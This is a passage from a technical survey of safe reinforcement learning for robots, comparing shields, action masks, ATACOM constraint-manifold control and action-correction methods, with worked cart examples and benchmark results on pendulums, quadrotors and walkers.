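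Other researchers have tried to learn the model. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (2018) uses a Gaussian process to bound the error in each predicted path, and guarantees safety with high probability if the true dynamics are as regular as the process assumes. Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024) combine learned models with plans that keep a tube of possible paths within the limits. Their method needs only recorded data from a safe controller, and they aim to minimise violations rather than rule them out.

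*Safety Assessment in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does not require the designer to specify which states are unsafe. It assumes that failure is permanent, as when a robot overturns or runs out of fuel. A state is therefore safe if the agent can move from it to a known safe state and back. The method uses predictive control to search for actions that make these moves. The assumption excludes limits that a system can exceed and then return within, such as a speed limit.

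### Checking a single backup controller

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) replaces the search with a simulation. The designer supplies a backup controller and a region Ω in which that controller keeps the system safe forever. For each nominal action a, the shield predicts the next state f(s, a) and simulates the backup controller from there for up to N steps. The agent may carry out a if the simulated system reaches Ω without violating a limit; otherwise, the backup controller acts.

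*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a state recoverable if the backup controller succeeds when started from it. The induction proof for the feasible set also applies to recoverable states, because the backup controller always moves from one recoverable state to another.

If the cart is at p = 0.8 with v = 0.6, accelerating at 0.5 for one step and then braking fully would stop it at p = 1.074, so the shield rejects that acceleration. The check finds exactly the safe action set in this case because no manoeuvre stops the cart sooner than full braking. If a car could swerve around an obstacle but its backup controller could only brake, the shield would reject some safe actions that a predictive filter might allow.

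The check requires N steps of simulation, and simulating a robot with dozens of joints for a second or two is routine. The main obstacle is therefore no longer the number of dimensions but finding a backup controller and a region in which it provably works. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) builds the backup from two parts, a recovery controller that brings the system near a resting point and a linear feedback controller that holds it there. Such a backup is easier to build for a wheeled robot, which can brake and stay put, than for a humanoid in mid-stride, which has to place its foot correctly before it can stand still and needs constant corrections even while standing.

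A fixed backup controller can also waste time. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, point out that fixed backups and random safe actions are chosen without considering their effect on later reward. Their shield simulates safe futures to update its estimate of each action's value, but it works only in discrete spaces.

Planning before every action may be too slow for fast machines. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Ideas from Model Predictive Control*, Schäfer, Rehrl and colleagues (2026) do the calculation offline. They use model predictive control to determine which combinations of state and action are safe, and at run time a filter projects each nominal action onto this stored set. They report successful exploration and stable learning on a real laboratory device with one degree of freedom.

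Storing the set on a grid brings back a problem that the online search avoided, because the number of entries grows exponentially with the number of state and action variables. A device with one joint has two state variables and one action, so a grid with 100 points per variable would need 10⁶ entries. A six-joint arm has 12 state variables and six torques, so it would need 10³⁶. A more compact description could reduce these numbers, but a test with one moving joint can't show whether it would.

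### Approximating the safe set with a neural network

*DeepReach* (2020) trains a neural network to output V for any state, instead of storing V on a grid. During training, it samples states at random and penalises the network wherever its output violates the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. Training requires a model of the motion, but the network's size does not have to grow exponentially with the number of variables.

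Wang and Wu (2023), in *Enhancing the Performance of DeepReach on High-Dimensional Systems through Optimizing Activation Functions*, tried to make the approximation more accurate by changing the function each unit of the network applies to its input. They began with a three-variable system and went on to a nine-variable collision problem involving several vehicles. A grid for nine variables would need 10¹⁸ cells, so this is a real gain, but nine is still far from the 58 variables of a humanoid's joints.

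However, the network's output has no guaranteed accuracy. For the cart with a disturbance of up to 0.2, the true value at p = 0.8 and v = 0.6 is 0.025. If the network is off by 0.03 and outputs −0.005, the filter will let the policy act in a state from which the cart may be unable to stop. A low average error during training does not rule this out, because the error in individual states can still be large enough to make the filter fail.

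Statistical tests can recover part of the guarantee afterwards. The tester draws random states that the network classifies as safe, simulates the system from each under the network's safest actions, and counts the violations. If 3,000 independent tests produce no violations, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of such states lead to one, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If some tests fail, the tester can add a safety margin by accepting only states with V below −δ, then repeat the test with new samples.

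The required number of tests does not depend on the number of state variables, so this is one of the few checks that scale. However, the result applies only to states drawn the same way as the test states, and a learning agent may spend most of its time in the small region that the tests missed. The simulated disturbances must also be as bad as those in the real system, and finding the worst disturbance is half of solving the original game.

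Later methods drop the requirement for a known model as well. In *Dyna-style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and Solowjow (2026) consider safety filters generally poorly suited to high-dimensional systems with unknown dynamics. Their algorithm trains both the policy and the filter using a learned model that estimates its own uncertainty. The filter steers the agent away from failures and from states where the model is unreliable, so the agent can visit more states as the model improves. Zhang and colleagues' humanoid filter instead learns its estimate of V from simulated experience.

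## Reshaping a continuous action space so that every choice is safe

A mask can remove the unsafe actions from a short list. In a continuous action space, where actions can't be listed individually, a designer can instead transform the policy's output so that the executed action always lies in the safe action set.

### Squeezing the action range into a safe box

Krasowski and colleagues proposed a simple version of this. Suppose an action dimension normally runs from l to u, and its safe range in the current state runs from lₛ to uₛ. The agent executes

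ã = lₛ + (a − l)(uₛ − lₛ)/(u − l),

calculated separately for each dimension. The lowest output becomes the lowest safe action, the highest becomes the highest safe action, and everything else keeps its relative position.

At p = 0.8 and v = 0.6, the cart's acceleration can range from −1 to 1, but only values from −1 to −0.648 are safe. The formula maps an output of 0.5 to −1 + 1.5 × 0.352/2 = −0.736. It also moves an output of −0.9, which was already safe, to −0.982. Because the formula changes nearly every action, Krasowski and colleagues warn against training the policy on the transformed actions. The learning algorithm should use the original outputs.

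Rescaling also affects what the agent explores. If an untrained policy spreads its proposals evenly from −1 to 1, projection maps 82% of them to exactly −0.648, while rescaling spreads them evenly over the safe interval.

The method requires the full action space and the safe set to be axis-aligned boxes with the same centre. In an axis-aligned box, each dimension has a fixed range that does not depend on the values in the other dimensions. The cart does not meet the same-centre condition, because no interval centred on zero is safe for it, but the formula still gives a safe action. Krasowski and colleagues acknowledge that fitting such a box inside the true safe set can make the agent overly cautious.

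### How much room a box wastes

The waste can grow quickly with the number of dimensions. Suppose the safe set is a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. The largest cube inside it has sides of length 2/√n, so it fills this fraction of the ball:

(2/√n)ⁿ / (π^(n/2) / Γ(n/2 + 1)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The results are:

| Action dimensions | Share of the ball that the cube fills |
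|---|---|
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 6 | 5.7% |
| 17 | 0.003% |
| 29 | 0.0000007% |

The practical loss is somewhat smaller than the loss in volume. In 17 dimensions, the cube's corners still touch the ball's surface, but an action that uses only one joint can reach just 24% of its safe range.

These numbers depend on the assumed shape of the safe set. If the only limits are separate torque limits for each joint, the safe set is a box and rescaling excludes no safe actions. Rescaling excludes more of a narrow diagonal set than of a ball. For example, the robot in the narrow corridor must turn its two wheels at equal speeds, so its safe actions form a diagonal line, and the only box that fits inside that line is a single point.

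### Masks for other convex sets

Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, extended masking to any convex set whose centre and boundary points can be computed. Allowing these more general sets mattered in their test on a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. The sum of its two thrusts controls its height and their difference controls its rotation, so the safe range of one thrust depends on the other. When they allowed only boxes, the program that computes the safe set often found no solution.

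For their quadrotors, Stolz and colleagues first compute a region Ω in which the drone can stay forever. In each state, they then stretch a template zonotope in the action space as far as they can while every action inside it still leads back into Ω. This is a convex optimisation problem, which solvers handle efficiently. The resulting zonotope has centre c and generators g₁ to g_P, which are the columns of a matrix G. They tried three ways of mapping the policy's output into this set.

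The ray mask draws a line from c through the proposed action a. It measures the distance along this line to the edge of the safe set, λₛ, and to the edge of the full action space, λ. The agent executes

ã = c + (λₛ/λ)(a − c).

For the cart, c = −0.824, and an output of 0.5 becomes −0.696. Policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO adjust the network's weights along ∇log π(a | s), multiplied by how much better the action turned out than average. Because each executed action comes from exactly one output, the mask multiplies each action's probability density by a factor that does not depend on the weights. The factor drops out of the gradient, so PPO needs no change.

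With the generator mask, the policy chooses the zonotope's coefficients β directly, each between −1 and 1, and the agent executes ã = c + Gβ. There are usually more generators than action dimensions, so several choices of β can give the same action and the gradient changes. If β has a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, the executed action is also normal, with mean c + Gμ and covariance GΣGᵀ. The gradient with respect to μ becomes

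Gᵀ(GΣGᵀ)⁻¹(ã − c − Gμ).

A normal distribution has no bounds, however, so the program has to clip β to the range from −1 to 1 to keep every action safe. This gradient does not account for the clipping.

The distributional mask is the closest equivalent of masking a list. It sets the policy's density to zero outside the safe set and rescales the rest:

πₘ(a | s) = π(a | s) / ∫ π(b | s) db for a ∈ Safe(s),

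with the integral running over Safe(s). No formula exists for drawing from this distribution, so the program takes a random walk inside the set, with n³ steps for n action dimensions. The exact gradient also contains the derivative of the integral. Stolz and colleagues could not compute that term and left it out, which introduces a bias.

### Scores on four tasks

In the simplest task, Seeker, a point in a plane must reach a goal behind a circular obstacle. Two tasks involve stabilising a quadrotor, one in a plane with two action dimensions and one in three-dimensional space with four. The last uses Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot with six joint torques. The length of its torque vector must not exceed 1, a limit that represents the maximum power of a battery and is unrelated to falling. Exceeding it ends the episode.

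Stolz and colleagues trained ten agents for each method, all with PPO. The average scores after training, where higher is better, were:

| Method | Seeker | Planar quadrotor | Quadrotor in space | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | −71.0 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1.2 |
| Ray mask | −20.5 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 |
| Generator mask | 18.6 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 |
| Distributional mask | −13.7 | −0.23 | −0.66 | not tested |

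Random replacement did about as well as the masks on the quadrotors and much worse on the other two tasks.

The walker's allowed actions form a ball that fills about 8% of the action space, so an untrained agent without a mask breaks the limit almost immediately, which explains its score of 1.2. With the limit switched off, PPO scored 2,178, only slightly more than with the ray mask, so the masked agents gave up little reward. Just 0.05% of PPO's actions in that run stayed within the limit. The ray mask's lead over the generator mask is less certain, because scores varied by 700 to 1,000 points within each method. The agent using the generator mask also had to choose 36 coefficients for six torques, and in early trials with 12 coefficients it did better than the agent using the ray mask.

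The masks slow training. Training on Seeker took about 3 minutes without a mask and 42 to 97 minutes with one, mainly because a new safe set had to be computed at every step. On the walker, training with the distributional mask would have taken about 60 hours, compared with 21 minutes for plain PPO. The mask's random walk takes 216 steps per action for six torques and would take 24,389 for 29 joints.

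The walker has the most action dimensions of any test, but its safe set is a ball that the designers fixed in advance. The largest safe set that Stolz and colleagues computed from a model of the motion was for the quadrotor moving in three dimensions, which has four action dimensions, 12 state variables and linear equations of motion. They write that obtaining the set can be a major challenge in practice. The set must also be convex, so if a car heading for a post can swerve left or right but not go straight on, the set has to leave out one of the two sides.

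Later work has continued to use the ray mask. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared a version that moves only unsafe actions with one that moves all actions smoothly. The smooth version produced better final policies on a pendulum, a quadrotor and an energy system, although it learned more slowly at first on the energy system. This suggests that a low intervention rate is a poor predictor of how well an agent will learn.

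*X-Safe* (2026) applies a ray mask to robot arms. It builds a safe polytope (a shape with flat faces) in the space of joint angles and shortens unsafe movements without changing their direction. It needs a description of the objects in the scene and the arm's forward kinematics, the formulas that give each part's position from the joint angles. These are much easier to obtain than a full model of the arm's motion, so the method transfers easily between arms. But kinematics don't describe how quickly an arm can stop, so safety also depends on the arm following the corrected movement closely.

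### Moving along the surface of the constraint

ATACOM, short for "Acting on the Tangent Space of the Constraint Manifold", starts from the formula for the constraint, rather than computing a safe set, and lets the policy move only in directions that keep the constraint satisfied. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), an article by the method's developers, explains the idea with a sphere.

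Suppose a point at position x has to stay on a sphere of radius 1 around the origin. It stays there as long as its velocity is always tangent to the sphere, meaning perpendicular to x. The tangent velocities form a plane, so two perpendicular directions b₁ and b₂ are enough to describe them all. The policy outputs two numbers, u₁ and u₂, and the point moves with velocity u₁b₁ + u₂b₂. Its squared distance from the origin changes at the rate

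2x · (u₁b₁ + u₂b₂) = 0,

whatever the policy chooses.

Most safety limits are inequalities, such as k(s) ≤ 0, and allow a whole region instead of a surface. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, turn each inequality into an equation by adding a slack variable μ ≥ 0, which measures the room left before the limit:

k(s) + μ = 0.

The state and the slack μ together now lie on a surface, and the agent moves along it. The designer makes μ change at a rate proportional to a function α(μ) that falls to zero as μ does, so the slack never reaches zero.

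For a point that sets its own velocity and must stay below p = 1, the slack is 1 − p. With α(μ) = 2μ, the policy's output u produces the velocity

dp/dt = 2μu / √(1 + 4μ²).

This is 0.37u at p = 0.8 and 0.10u at p = 0.95. A control barrier function with a gain of 2 capped the speed at almost the same values, 0.4 and 0.1. But the barrier didn't restrict motion away from the limit, while ATACOM's formula slows the point in both directions. A steeper α reduces this distortion but requires more frequent control updates.

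Many systems also drift towards a limit without any action. The complete controller is

(a, u_μ) = −J⁺ψ − λJ⁺c + Bu.

Here a is the executed action and u_μ changes the slack. The drift ψ is the rate at which the constraint values would change with no action, and the matrix J relates a and u_μ to those values. Its pseudoinverse, J⁺, finds the smallest correction. The first term cancels the drift. The second pulls the system back if c = k + μ is not zero, with a strength λ that the designer sets. The columns of B are the tangent directions, and u is the policy's output.

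For the braking cart, the constraint can include the braking distance, k = p + v²/2 − 1. At p = 0.8 and v = 0.6, with the same α, cancelling the drift takes an acceleration of −0.996. Policy outputs from −1 to 1 shift this by at most 0.07, so the cart brakes almost fully whatever the policy does. The simpler k = p − 1 fails for the same reason as the barrier 1 − p did. Liu and colleagues' remedy for this works much like the exponential control barrier function. Their safety theorem assumes that a suitable action within the motors' limits always exists, and that the number of constraints at their limits never exceeds the number of action dimensions.

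### The error from discrete steps

A robot's computer holds each command for a short time, so the robot moves in short straight steps, and a straight step along a tangent leaves a curved surface. On the unit sphere, a step of length 0.1 takes the point to a distance of √1.01, or about 1.005, from the center. Every further step adds 0.01 to the squared distance, so after 100 steps the point is at √2, or about 1.41. With steps one-tenth as long, it would be at about 1.05 after travelling the same total length.

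The second term of the controller limits this build-up. If each step also removes half of the current error, the point settles about 0.01 outside the sphere. According to Robohub, the violation can't be zero in discrete time, but more frequent control can make it as small as desired. Liu and colleagues prove that the violation stays bounded if the model's error is bounded. On a real machine, ATACOM therefore guarantees only that violations are bounded, so the designer has to set the constraint slightly inside the true limit.

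### From moving obstacles to air hockey

Liu and colleagues tested ATACOM with a point robot among moving obstacles, using a simple hand-written policy. With ten obstacles on fixed paths, each moving at up to half the robot's speed, every run reached the target without a collision when the robot knew the obstacles' exact velocities. The success rate fell to 93% when the robot had to estimate velocities from noisy positions, and to 55% when it treated the obstacles as stationary. When the obstacles were as fast as the robot, only 90% of runs succeeded even with exact velocities, because several obstacles could get so close to the robot that no action avoided them all.

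The main test was air hockey with a seven-joint KUKA arm. The policy receives 33 observations and sets seven joint velocities. There are 21 constraints: 14 on joint positions, five that keep the end of the arm at the right height and within the table's edges, and two that keep the elbow and shoulder from hitting the table. In simulation, with an accurate model, 0.1% of training episodes broke a constraint. Liu and colleagues attribute these violations mainly to the control rate of 50 Hz and the arm not following its commands exactly. Violations became more common when the model overstated the arm's top speed, because the arm could not carry out the commands meant to keep it safe.

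The policy trained in simulation scored on 87% of shots in simulation but only 12% on the real table. After learning on the real arm for 3,000 shots over about 24 hours, it scored on 71%, compared with 30% for a conventional planner. The largest constraint violation in the evaluations stayed close to zero. This is stronger evidence than most methods in this field have, because the policy kept changing while it ran on a real machine with seven joints. However, the evidence covers only one task, and the arm was bolted in place.

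*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022) extends the constraints to complex shapes by using neural networks to estimate the distance to them, so the designer does not have to write a formula for each object. The safety guarantee then depends on how accurate those estimates are. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025) applies ATACOM to the output of large pretrained models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. It covers critical parts of the robot with spheres and keeps the spheres a minimum distance from obstacles. The safety calculation has to run more often than the model, because the robot's state can change between the model's actions.

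### Learning how much to scale an action

The learned scaling of Dawood and colleagues requires neither a safe set nor a constraint formula. The agent only needs a signal that reports a cost when it violates a limit. The method trains the network that chooses the scaling factors ρ to minimise

βQ_c(s, ρ ⊙ a) − λ ∑ log ρᵢ,

where Q_c is the learned estimate of future cost, β and λ are weights, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The first term favours smaller actions if they lower the expected cost. The second grows without limit as any factor approaches zero, which stops the network from simply switching the robot off.

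Using a single factor for all dimensions would work like a ray mask whose centre is always the zero action, except that a learned guess replaces the distance to the edge. Training doesn't guarantee that the guess is right, and the network learns about violations by causing them. In one test of a million training steps, the accumulated cost was still rising at the end and went from 388 to 412 over the last 100,000 steps. It reached 849 with strong noise in the observations and actions.

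### What each method has to know

| Method | Needed in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Box rescaling | A safe box for every state | Guaranteed safe if the box is |
| Stolz and colleagues' masks | A convex safe set for every state | Guaranteed safe if the set is |
| *X-Safe* | Forward kinematics and the objects in the scene | Safe if the arm follows the corrected movement |
| ATACOM | Constraint formulas, their derivatives and a motion model | Bounded violations while a suitable action exists |
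| Dawood and colleagues' scaling | A cost signal | Fewer violations, no guarantee |

For the masks, computing the safe set takes much more computation than mapping the policy's output into it. ATACOM's constraint formula is usually much easier to write, but the designer may have to account for future consequences in it by hand, as with the cart's braking distance.

ATACOM's calculation would therefore scale well to a humanoid's joint limits. With 29 joints and an upper and lower limit for each, J has 58 rows and 87 columns, which is small for a modern computer. For balance, ATACOM lacks a formula k(s), as do control barrier functions. A mask would need a safe set computed from the same missing information.

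## Three ways of correcting actions compared on a pendulum and a quadrotor

Replacement, projection and masking can all use the same safe action set, so researchers can test which one lets an agent learn best. Krasowski and colleagues compared all three on two small simulated systems, a pendulum and a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. Replacement did best on average, but the ranking changed with the learning algorithm.

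### What researchers had tested before

Krasowski and colleagues began with a literature search in two databases, which returned 620 papers. Titles and abstracts narrowed these to 160, and a close reading left 47 that guarantee safety both during training and afterwards. Papers that only verify a finished policy did not count. Of the 47, 20 propose methods that are not tied to one application:

| Correction | Works | Actions | Test systems |
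|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 9 | 6 continuous, 3 discrete | Quadrotors, pendulum, cart with a pole, grid worlds, cruise control, highway driving, mobile robot |
| Projection | 8 | All continuous | Quadrotors, pendulum, robot arms, two-dimensional linear systems, cruise control, mobile robot |
| Masking | 3 | All discrete | Cruise control, grid world |

None of the 47 works uses a legged robot, and only a handful include experiments on physical machines. Nobody in this literature had masked continuous actions, so Krasowski and colleagues devised the box rescaling formula to include masking in their comparison.

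Earlier comparisons had been narrower. One found that agents learned cruise control slightly faster with masking than with projection. Another found that the agent reached its goals less often with masking than with projection, but the masked agent had only three actions to choose from.

### One safe set for every method

The pendulum has two state variables, its angle and its angular speed, and one action, a torque. The motor can produce about three times gravity's maximum torque, so it can push the pendulum upright from any angle. The quadrotor has six state variables: two positions, two speeds, its tilt and its rate of tilt. Its two actions are a thrust and a tilt command of up to 15° either way. A random disturbance changes its acceleration by up to 0.1 m/s² in each direction, about 1% of gravity. In both tasks, the agent earns the most reward by holding the system still at a target.

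For each system, Krasowski and colleagues computed in advance a safe set that the system can always stay inside despite the disturbance. The main strength of the design is that all three methods used the same set. Otherwise, a method might score higher only because its set was larger. But checking an action against the set requires converting the set to a list of half-spaces, which takes too much computation for larger systems.

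They trained each method with five learning algorithms and ten random seeds. Two of the algorithms were versions of PPO, one with continuous and one with discrete actions. PPO is on-policy, so it learns only from actions that its latest policy chose. The other three, TD3, SAC and DQN, are off-policy and can also learn from older data or from another controller's actions. Training lasted 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the quadrotor.

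### Violations, reward and interventions

No agent with a safeguard ever violated a limit. On the quadrotor, the policies learned by continuous PPO, TD3 and SAC without a safeguard had violation rates of 94 to 96% in the final test. The agents with safeguards also earned more reward early in training than those without, and converged about as fast or faster.

The pendulum hardly separated the methods. With TD3 and DQN, for example, every safeguarded policy scored between −0.07 and −0.09 and needed no corrections by the end. The quadrotor showed clearer differences. The table gives the average score of the trained policies, where closer to zero is better, and the intervention rate in brackets:

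| Algorithm | Random replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.39 (23%) | −0.31 (47%) | −0.43 |
| PPO, discrete | −0.13 (2%) | −0.34 (46%) | −0.25 |
| TD3 | −0.19 (12%) | −0.25 (26%) | −0.16 |
| DQN | −0.05 (0%) | −0.09 (12%) | −0.15 |

Over these four algorithms, replacement averaged −0.19, while projection and masking both averaged about −0.25. Replacement again beat projection with SAC, scoring −0.15 against −0.20, but projection did best with continuous PPO and masking with TD3. Many of the gaps are small compared with the spread of the scores. With TD3, for example, masking led replacement by 0.03, and the standard deviations were 0.03 and 0.04.

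The masking column has no intervention rates because Krasowski and colleagues used a different measure for masking. For replacement and projection, they counted the steps on which the safeguard changed the action. Masking never changes an action in this sense, so they compared the average size of the safe action set during an episode with its size at the target. Their finding that replacement relied on the safeguard less than masking did therefore compares two different quantities.

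They also report that low intervention rates often went together with high rewards. With continuous PPO, however, projection intervened on twice as many steps as replacement and still earned higher rewards.

The kind of replacement also mattered. A backup controller beat random replacement with continuous PPO, scoring −0.27, but fell far behind it with discrete PPO, scoring −0.34. An earlier study of energy systems had found the backup controller better. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that it is still unclear how much the replacement strategy matters, especially on harder tasks.

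### Why projection crowds the edge

Projection moves every unsafe proposal to the edge of the safe action set, so the agent tries actions at the edge far more often than those inside. For the cart at position 0.8 and speed 0.6, projection changes most of an untrained policy's proposals to exactly −0.648, whereas random replacement spreads them over the whole safe interval.

An action on the edge can also leave fewer safe actions for the next step. The braking formula gives these ranges for the cart:

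| Executed acceleration | Safe accelerations at the next step |
|---|---|
| −0.648, the projected action | only −1 |
| −0.824, the average random replacement | −1 to −0.79 |
| −1, full braking | −1 to −0.58 |

After the filter projects an action, almost any new proposal triggers another correction. Krasowski and colleagues saw this on their systems, where a few unsafe proposals in a row quickly shrank the safe action set to almost nothing. Small numerical errors could then keep the solver from finding any safe action, in which case the filter had to reuse an earlier solution or call a backup controller. Krasowski and colleagues suggest projecting to a point inside the edge of the safe action set, at a distance that the agent learns.

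Projection also gives the agent less reason to stop making unsafe proposals. Suppose the cart earns more reward the faster it moves. The best safe acceleration is then −0.648, and projection replaces any unsafe proposal with it. With random replacement, an unsafe proposal earns only the average reward of the safe actions, so the agent gains by learning to propose −0.648 itself. This probably contributes to projection's higher intervention rates.

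*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem called action aliasing. Suppose a drone has two thrusts whose sum must not exceed 1. Projection turns the proposals (0.9, 0.5) and (1.1, 0.7) into the same action, (0.7, 0.3). Both proposals produce the same motion and reward, so the agent cannot learn from the reward that the first was closer to being safe. A perfect network for estimating rewards would give a flat estimate along the line between the two proposals, leaving the policy no gradient to follow in that direction.

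### What to write down when the action changes

A learning algorithm needs a record of each step: the state, the action, the next state and the reward. When the safeguard changes an action, the designer must decide which action to record. Suppose the policy proposes an acceleration of 0.5 for the cart and the safeguard executes −0.8. Krasowski and colleagues compared four options:

- The naive record contains the proposed 0.5 and the reward that −0.8 earned.
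- The adaption penalty also contains the proposed 0.5, but subtracts a penalty from the reward.
- The safe action record contains the executed −0.8 and its reward.
- The option called "both" stores one record with the penalty and one with the executed action.

Averaging their final quadrotor scores over the five algorithms gives the following results, again with intervention rates in brackets:

| Record | Random replacement | Projection |
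|---|---|---|
| Naive | −0.18 (8%) | −0.24 (37%) |
| Adaption penalty | −0.16 (6%) | −0.21 (24%) |
| Safe action | −0.25 (36%) | −0.27 (44%) |
| Both | −0.24 (17%) | −0.24 (30%) |

The adaption penalty worked best for both methods, even though it was only a fixed amount per intervention. This comparison did not include masking, because an agent with a continuous mask should learn from its original outputs.

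Recording the executed action was most harmful with PPO. With discrete PPO and random replacement, the agent that learned from executed actions scored −0.42, and the safeguard still intervened on 82% of steps after training. With the penalty, the agent scored −0.11 and the safeguard did not intervene. On the pendulum, continuous PPO with projection scored −1.14 when it learned from executed actions and about −0.07 with each of the other records.

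A short calculation shows why. Suppose PPO draws its proposals for the cart from a normal distribution with mean μ = 0.5 and standard deviation σ = 0.3. A recorded action b pushes the mean by an amount proportional to

(b − μ)/σ²,

multiplied by how much better the action did than expected. For a proposal one standard deviation from the mean, this factor is 3.3 in size. For the projected action −0.648 it is −12.8, and for full braking it is −16.7. A corrected action therefore pushes the policy several times as hard as one that the policy would normally choose. If the corrected action did worse than expected, the push reverses and drives the proposals further into the unsafe range. PPO limits the size of each update, but it still treats the action as its own choice.

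Krasowski and colleagues write that recording the executed action helps projection and harms replacement, because replacement usually changes the action more. In their final scores, it helped projection only with the off-policy algorithms. TD3 improved from −0.25 to −0.21 and DQN from −0.09 to −0.06, while both versions of PPO got worse. They recommend using the penalty where possible and recording the executed action only for off-policy learning.

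*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the simpler advice that the critic, the network that estimates future reward, should learn from the executed action and not only from the unsafe proposal. This suits TD3 and SAC, whose critics score individual actions. PPO's critic scores only states, so which action is recorded affects PPO's policy update, where using the executed action did harm.

Markgraf and colleagues tested penalties on four tasks, this time proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. Such a penalty restores the missing slope because it shrinks as proposals get closer to the safe set. With A2C, another on-policy algorithm, it clearly improved results on a pendulum and a planar quadrotor and helped slightly on an energy system. It made results slightly worse on the fourth task, where a point must find a short path around obstacles. On the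 pendulum, large penalties could also do substantial harm, so the benefit depended on a suitable weight. Thumm and colleagues also struggled to find a suitable penalty for their button-pressing robot.

### Learning through the safeguard

The algorithms so far treat the safeguard as part of the outside world. A designer can instead treat it as the last layer of the policy and calculate how the executed action changes with the proposed one. For projection onto a flat edge with perpendicular unit vector n, this derivative is the matrix

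I − nnᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix. In the example of the two thrusts, it has 0.5 on the diagonal and −0.5 elsewhere. Raising one thrust and lowering the other passes through unchanged, but raising both by the same amount gives zero. At a corner of the safe set, where two limits meet, the whole matrix is zero.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same whether the safeguard is part of the policy or outside it, and that for algorithms such as A2C every update is identical. With TD3, several training runs failed to converge when the safeguard was part of the policy, and the version with an outside safeguard did clearly better on three of the four tasks. The zeros in the derivative affect every update of the inner version, whereas an outside safeguard hinders learning only to the extent that the critic has learned the flat region accurately. Adding a term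 for the distance between the original and corrected actions let the inner version match or beat the outer version with penalties, but it took 3 to 12 times as long to compute.

*Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* depends on this derivative much more. PPO and TD3 estimate from experience how to improve the policy. Analytic-gradient methods use a simulator that can calculate how the reward changes with each action. With a safeguard in between, the chain rule for one step gives

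∂r/∂a = (∂r/∂ã + ∂r/∂s′ · ∂s′/∂ã) · ∂ã/∂a,

where a is the proposed action, ã the executed action and s′ the next state. If the last factor is zero, the policy learns nothing from that step, however accurate the simulator is.

For the cart, projection makes this factor zero for every unsafe proposal. The ray mask, which shrinks proposals towards the centre of the safe set, gives 0.096 for proposals above the centre, a weak signal but in the right direction. Replacement, which did best in the earlier comparison, can't be used for this kind of learning, because the executed action jumps when a proposal crosses the edge of the safe set and no longer depends on the proposal beyond that edge.

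The paper adapted projection and the ray mask and tested them on three control tasks. According to its summary, the agents' final performance was at least as good as with unsafe training or methods without analytic gradients, and they needed no more experience to learn. This is evidence that a safety guarantee need not reduce performance on small systems. Walking is harder for analytic gradients because contact with the ground can make them change abruptly, although some algorithms reduce this problem by learning a smoother estimate of future reward.

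### The guarantee and the ranking

The claim that all three methods are safe rests on the induction proof that safe actions keep a system safe. The proof holds for any number of state variables if its assumptions are met. No violations occurred in the experiment, which shows that the programs worked as intended, but the proof does not depend on this result.

The ranking is empirical and has no proof behind it. It averages results over five algorithms and rests almost entirely on the quadrotor, because the methods performed similarly on the pendulum. Using ten seeds per algorithm reduces the effect of chance, but doesn't show how the methods would rank on another system.

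Krasowski and colleagues argue that their results are likely to transfer even though the systems they tested were small. Engineers often verify a complex machine through a simpler model with few variables, adding a disturbance term to cover the difference. They can check the model against recordings of the real machine. The humanoid filter SHIELD took roughly this approach. It modeled the robot as a moving point and added a margin for tracking error.

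This argument works only if the disturbance term can be small. At position 0.8, the cart's highest safe speed towards its limit is 0.63. If the model must allow for an unknown push of up to half the cart's braking power, that speed falls to 0.45. It falls to 0.20 if the push can reach nine-tenths of the braking power, and if the push can exceed the braking power, the cart has no safe state. The quadrotor's disturbance was only about 1% of gravity. For a walking robot, a simple model has to allow for uncertain footholds, impacts and errors in the robot's mass, like the one Muraccioli and colleagues found. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that the guarantee requires tight bounds on the next state, and that finding them for complex systems is still an active area of research. Recordings help only partly, because they can't include disturbances that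 haven't happened yet.

Even with a tight model, the safety guarantee would carry over to the full machine more readily than the ranking of the methods. The simple model makes the safety check smaller, but the agent still has to learn on the full machine. If the policy chooses three velocities, its problem resembles the quadrotor's. If it chooses 29 joint targets, random replacement discards all 29 whenever their combination is unsafe, while projection may need to change only a few. This difference could reverse the ranking, and an experiment with two actions can't test whether it does.

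The choice of task may matter as much as the number of joints. Markgraf and colleagues point out that in their pendulum and quadrotor tasks, which closely resemble those of the earlier comparison, the target lies at the centre of the safe set. Moving towards the target then improves both safety and reward, but projection leaves the agent at the edge, far from the best states. In their obstacle task, the best safe action usually lies on the edge, where projection puts it. They did not test replacement or masking, so their results don't show whether projection would have outperformed those methods there.

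Later results only partly support the ranking. In experiments by Stolz and colleagues, random replacement performed about as well as the improved masks on the quadrotors but much worse on the obstacle task and the two-legged walker. The walker's safe actions fill so little of its action space that, early in training, replacement would replace most of the agent's proposed actions with random ones. Jin and colleagues still cite replacement as the best performer, but they rely on the original benchmark and did not repeat the comparison.

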